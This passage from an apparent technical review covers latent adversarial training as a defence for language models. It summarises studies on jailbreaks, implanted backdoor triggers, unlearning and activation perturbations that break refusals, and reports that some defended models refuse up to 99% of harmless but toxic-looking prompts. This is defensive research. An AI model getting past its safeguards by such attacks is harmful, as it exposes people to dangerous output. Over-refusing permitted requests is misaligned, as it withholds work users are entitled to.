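In practice, the method still raised accuracy on unaltered graphs from 81.4% to 82.3% on one citation network and from 70.9% to 72.1% on another, and left it about the same on a third. An attack that edits edges succeeded less often against the defended network than against an ordinary one, and so did a version that also edits node features. But both versions choose their edits using a simplified linear network, so an attack designed for the defended network might succeed more often.

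Even complete robustness to changes in $Z$ would not prove robustness to edited edges. The matrix $\tilde A$ appears in both layers, so editing an edge changes both the tail and the activations that enter it. The containment proof applies only if the tail stays the same.

### Looking for failures without knowing the trigger

Researchers also hoped that LAT would find failures in language models even when nobody knows which inputs trigger them. Casper and colleagues credit this idea to earlier posts by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn. The proposal is to let a program or another model change the target model's activations until the target misbehaves, then train the target model to behave well despite those changes.

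Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password of 20 letters and digits. There are about $7\times10^{35}$ possible passwords, so a search through prompts has almost no chance of finding the right one. But the password must affect the model's output through its activations. If one neuron detects the password, an attacker with access to the activations can switch that neuron on directly, and training can then weaken its effect.

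The attacker's changes to the activations need limits, because large enough changes near the output can make any model produce any text, and training against those teaches the model nothing useful. If the limits are too tight, the attacker may never reach the switch. The search can also fail if the model spreads the signal over many neurons in a way that gradients don't reveal.

### One training step in a language model

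For each prompt $x$, targeted LAT uses a good answer $y$ and a bad answer $\tilde y$. If the prompt is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde y$ goes along with the request. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the bad answer most likely, and training then makes the good answer more likely under that perturbation:

$$\eta^*=\arg\min_{\|\eta\|\le r}L\big(h(g(x)+\eta),\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[L\big(h(g(x)+\eta^*),y\big)\Big].$$

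Untargeted LAT has no $\tilde y$, so its attacker only raises the loss on the good answer, which it can do by making the model write nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the untargeted version protected about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They perturb it only at the prompt's tokens, because the good and bad answers contain different tokens. Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, so they used four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

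Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, use a variant that trains on statements about personality. For the statement "I insult people", the good answer disagrees and the bad answer agrees. One training step works as follows:

1. Add perturbations to the token embeddings and to the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.
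2. Take 16 gradient steps that make agreement more likely, keeping the perturbations within a radius of 6.
3. Update the model four times on the same batch to make disagreement more likely under the perturbations.

Suppose the model initially agrees with a probability of 1%, which corresponds to a loss of about 4.6 on the bad answer. If the search raises that probability to 60%, the loss falls to about 0.5, and the four updates then have a clear mistake to correct.

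LAT for language models does not normally freeze the layers before the perturbation. Casper and colleagues minimise the loss over the weights of both front and tail. Many later studies freeze the original weights and train small added matrices instead, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put these matrices in every layer, so the front's output still changes during training.

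### Held-out attacks and implanted triggers

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on three tasks. They first trained each model on data containing hidden triggers, known as trojans, that cause a chosen wrong response. Then they trained it further on clean data with one of three kinds of change: adversarial changes to the input, adversarial changes to a hidden layer, or random changes of the same size to a hidden layer. For text, they applied the input changes to word embeddings, so no method trained on altered text.

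They varied the size of the perturbations and compared each method's best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. On ImageNet, LAT produced all of the best trade-offs, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for the trojans. Measured by area under the trade-off curve, LAT's improvement was 68% greater than that of input-level training, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image. It was only 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by natural features.

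The gains on text were smaller. One model had to detect descriptions of people being injured, and the test included misleading examples written by humans. LAT improved results only about 1% more than embedding-level training did, and neither method was better across every trade-off.

The third task was to make Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, forget undesirable text and eight trojans. Casper and colleagues ran it with two sets of training conversations. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding-level training with one set but worse with the other, even though the trojans were the same in both cases. Under some settings, every method, including LAT, made a trojan harder to remove.

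The results also depended on where in the network the attack was applied. Casper and colleagues compared several layers and chose one that gave good ordinary and robust performance: layer 3 of 24 for the injury classifier, layer 4 of 32 for Llama 2, and a point after all the convolutions for the image network. Developers who don't know what failure to expect can't test for it when choosing a layer, so they may get weaker results. Casper and colleagues describe LAT as less predictable and harder to configure than input-level training.

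### Aiming at a known kind of failure

Targeted LAT depends less on luck because the developer specifies the bad behaviour to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The table shows how often attacks on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model succeeded. The last column gives results for refusal training combined with perturbations of both embeddings and hidden layers.

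| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer already begun for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| First token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Second token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

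None of these attacks perturbs the activations directly, so training against hidden perturbations also protected against text attacks. But refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the embedding perturbations from that of the hidden ones, but in a similar experiment on Llama 2, adding the hidden perturbations gave the best average robustness.

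An automatic grader decided which attacks had succeeded. After checking its decisions by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the reported successes were false positives. The true success rates may be lower, and differences of one or two percentage points mean little. The researchers could still jailbreak the defended model with a handwritten prompt that presented a harmful question as innocent curiosity.

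The clearest gains were in removing backdoors (trojans), which make a chat model comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger is present. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with different triggers and trained them to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. They then added the triggers and had a separate model score the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. One model scored −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after preference training alone, and 2.7 after preference training with LAT. With LAT, every model's answers became much safer, and general knowledge scores fell by less than one point compared with preference training alone.

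These backdoors suited the method because they all produced the behaviour that the attack targeted. The trojans that Casper and colleagues implanted in Llama 2 produced nonsense strings, which their untargeted attack was not designed to elicit. Targeted LAT can work when the developer doesn't know the trigger, but the developer needs a rough idea of the response.

In a third experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. LAT improved two existing methods and made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it evidently remained. Retraining the models on just two examples, up to 20 times, recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in those trained with it.

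### Protection against text attacks

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether robustness carries over from activations to text. Its experiments use language models as classifiers, for instance to decide whether a film review is positive. Each review has a correct label, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's view of what counts as harmful. The attacker uses gradients to choose tokens to append to the review. The table shows how often the attack changed a correct answer on film reviews.

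| Training | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 3B | Pythia, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Text attacks | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Perturbed hidden layers (LAT) | 2% | 10% | 14% |

LAT protected all three models better than training on text attacks did, although He and colleagues note that more rounds of text-attack training might have helped. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 95% or 96% with LAT, one to five points lower than without a defence. The experiment is good evidence that perturbing hidden layers during training can protect a model against attacks on its text input, at least when the attack adds tokens to the end.

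LAT also did well when Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They tested four models against thirteen jailbreak methods, and LAT reached higher peak safety on three of them. On the fourth model, the two defences were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's general usefulness more. LAT also used about twice as much training data.

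Chen and colleagues found a large gap in LAT's protection. They tested seven attacks on three models, including one that disguises a request using computer code. An automatic grader gave higher scores to more harmful answers. The table averages the scores for the six attacks other than the code attack.

| Model | Six attacks, before | Six attacks, after LAT | Code attack, before | Code attack, after LAT |
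|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 30.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 14.6 | 4.5 | 22.3 | 19.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 55.0 | 11.1 | 25.9 | 22.8 |

LAT cut the average score for the six other attacks by more than two thirds on every model, but barely changed the score for the code attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's fixed target during training. If the attacker always pushes the model towards the same kind of compliant answer, the model doesn't learn to resist other kinds.

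Their own attacker searches, without a target answer, for many perturbations at an early layer that each shift a later layer's activations a long way. Each shift should be consistent across prompts but differ in direction from the others. The attacker puts each perturbation's average shift in a column of a matrix and maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 3) give a nuclear norm of 6, while two shifts of (3, 0) give about 4.2, so the search favours shifts in different directions.

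Training on these perturbations reduced the code attack to between 6.3 and 8.9. On Qwen, 64 varied perturbations protected the model as well as the full set of 512, and both protected it better than a single targeted perturbation. This supports the idea that variety matters. However, Chen and colleagues ran LAT as a baseline for their own method, and researchers often tune baselines less carefully.

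Merzouk and colleagues also reran targeted LAT and found more successful attacks than Sheshadri and colleagues had reported. They explain that they stopped training when the model's general ability began to fall. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the original, but it shows that some of LAT's protection can come with a loss of usefulness.

### Refused requests and lost ability

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a fair test must include harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and their defended Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of them. Other researchers used harmless prompts that sound more dangerous and found that LAT caused many more refusals. In Chen and colleagues' tests, LAT raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 5.6% to 21.5% on Qwen, from 10.0% to 38.4% on Llama and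 from 1.2% to 4.7% on Mistral.

Merzouk and colleagues used an especially difficult set of harmless prompts that look toxic. The original Qwen 3 model refused 53% of them. After LAT it refused 99%, so it could hardly distinguish these prompts from harmful ones. With their own method, which protected the model about as well as LAT, it refused 66%.

Scores on tests of general ability usually fell by a few points. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model dropped from 63.8% to 61.3% on a broad knowledge test. Chen and colleagues report losses of 1.3 to 4.3 points in the average score on three academic tests.

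The personality experiment gives another reason not to rely on attack success alone. Merzouk and colleagues trained a Qwen 3 model on only 66 negative statements, none of which mentioned harmful requests, and attacks on it almost never succeeded afterward. But when they reversed the correct answers or shuffled them randomly, training for long enough also made attacks fail, and the model lost much of its general ability. Perturbation training can apparently stop harmful answers partly by damaging the model, whatever it is meant to teach.

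### A cheaper version with a frozen front

He and colleagues also developed a version of LAT that does freeze the layers before the attack. They freeze the entire language model and train one small module at or after the attacked layer. The module changes an activation $z$ to

$$z+R^{\mathsf T}(Wz+b-Rz),$$

where the rows of $R$ pick out a few directions in activation space. The module replaces the activation's values along those directions with values that it predicts from the whole activation, and leaves the rest alone. For example, let $z=(2,5)$, $R=(1,0)$, $W=(0,\,0.2)$ and $b=0$. The module predicts the first number as $0.2\times5=1$ and outputs $(1,5)$. If an attacker changes the 2 to a 3, the output is still $(1,5)$.

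As in a COLT stage, the earlier layers are frozen, so training cannot inflate their activations to make the perturbations relatively smaller. To save more computation, He and colleagues search for perturbations on a copy of the model that omits the quarter of feed-forward neurons whose activity least affects the loss.

This version trains at most 0.02% as many parameters as the full model and needs on average about 30% less computation per step than LAT, but it protects less well. The token search succeeded on 15% of film reviews for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 33% for Pythia, compared with 2%, 10% and 14% with LAT.

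The difference doesn't measure the effect of freezing the layers before the attack, because almost all the weights after it are frozen too. The reduced copy also accounts for part of the gap. On Pythia, searching with the full model instead of the reduced copy lowered the attack's success rate from 33% to 26%. To isolate the effect of freezing, one would train every layer after the attack in full and freeze only the earlier ones.

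The module's position also mattered. On Pythia, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the module covered only the last token and 26% of the time when it covered the last 20. Later layers combine information from many tokens, so an attack on an uncovered token can still affect the answer. Placing the module near the end of the network worked poorly, perhaps because the perturbation had already spread too far.

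### Random perturbations

A random perturbation, which requires no search, can be enough to overcome a model's refusals. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random numbers to one layer's activations each time the model produced a token. They tested every layer in this way on 100 harmful requests. For 89% of the requests to a Qwen 2.5 chat model, the perturbation produced a harmful answer at one or more layers. At the most vulnerable layer alone, it worked for 45%. A single gradient step raised these figures to 100% and 74%.

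Gu and colleagues describe such shifts as minor, but their formula gives each perturbation the same mean and spread as the activation it alters, and therefore the same Euclidean length. For example, the activation (1, 3) has mean 2 and spread 1, so its perturbation could be (3, 1), which is just as long. Their result shows that refusals can fail under large disturbances inside the model, but it provides little evidence about how easily a prompt could cause the same disturbances.

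They also fine-tuned models while perturbing the layers where attacks had worked. This made the models more resistant to hidden-layer attacks held out of training. Those tests also perturbed activations, so they don't show that the models resist attacks made through text.

Casper and colleagues compare random and adversarial perturbations of the same size more directly. On images, LAT gave better trade-offs than random perturbations throughout. On the injury classifier, it did better at the most balanced trade-offs but not everywhere. Searching for adversarial perturbations seems to help, but how much depends on the task.

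### Why the proofs do not carry over

Certified training on images computes an outer region, but none of these language-model methods does. Sheshadri and colleagues choose the ball's radius by trying several values and comparing the results, so the radius has no known relation to the texts an attacker can write.

The $r/L$ bound can't establish that relation, because it covers only inputs close to the original. Swapping a token replaces its embedding with another token's, which may be far outside that range.

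Attacks that lengthen the prompt cause a more basic problem. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a 20-token request produces 81,920 activations at each layer. If an attacker wraps the request in a story that brings the prompt to 200 tokens, there are 819,200. LAT perturbs the original activations without adding any, so no ball around them can contain those of the longer prompt. Yet jailbreaks often work by adding text, and LAT does protect against many of them. Containment doesn't explain this protection, so it must come from something the model learns about its activations in general.

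Listing every possible attack is also impractical. If an attacker may append any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{100}$ possible endings, so the reachable set is finite but too large to check exhaustively.

He and colleagues cite *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) to justify training on continuous perturbations. They also prove that if their own module returns every attacked activation to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its clean value, then the next layer's attention output, which combines information across tokens, changes by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ at the last token. The bound assumes that the attack affects only the tokens the module covers. They do not prove that a module trained on perturbations in a ball will bring the activations produced by an attacker's text that close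 to their clean values.
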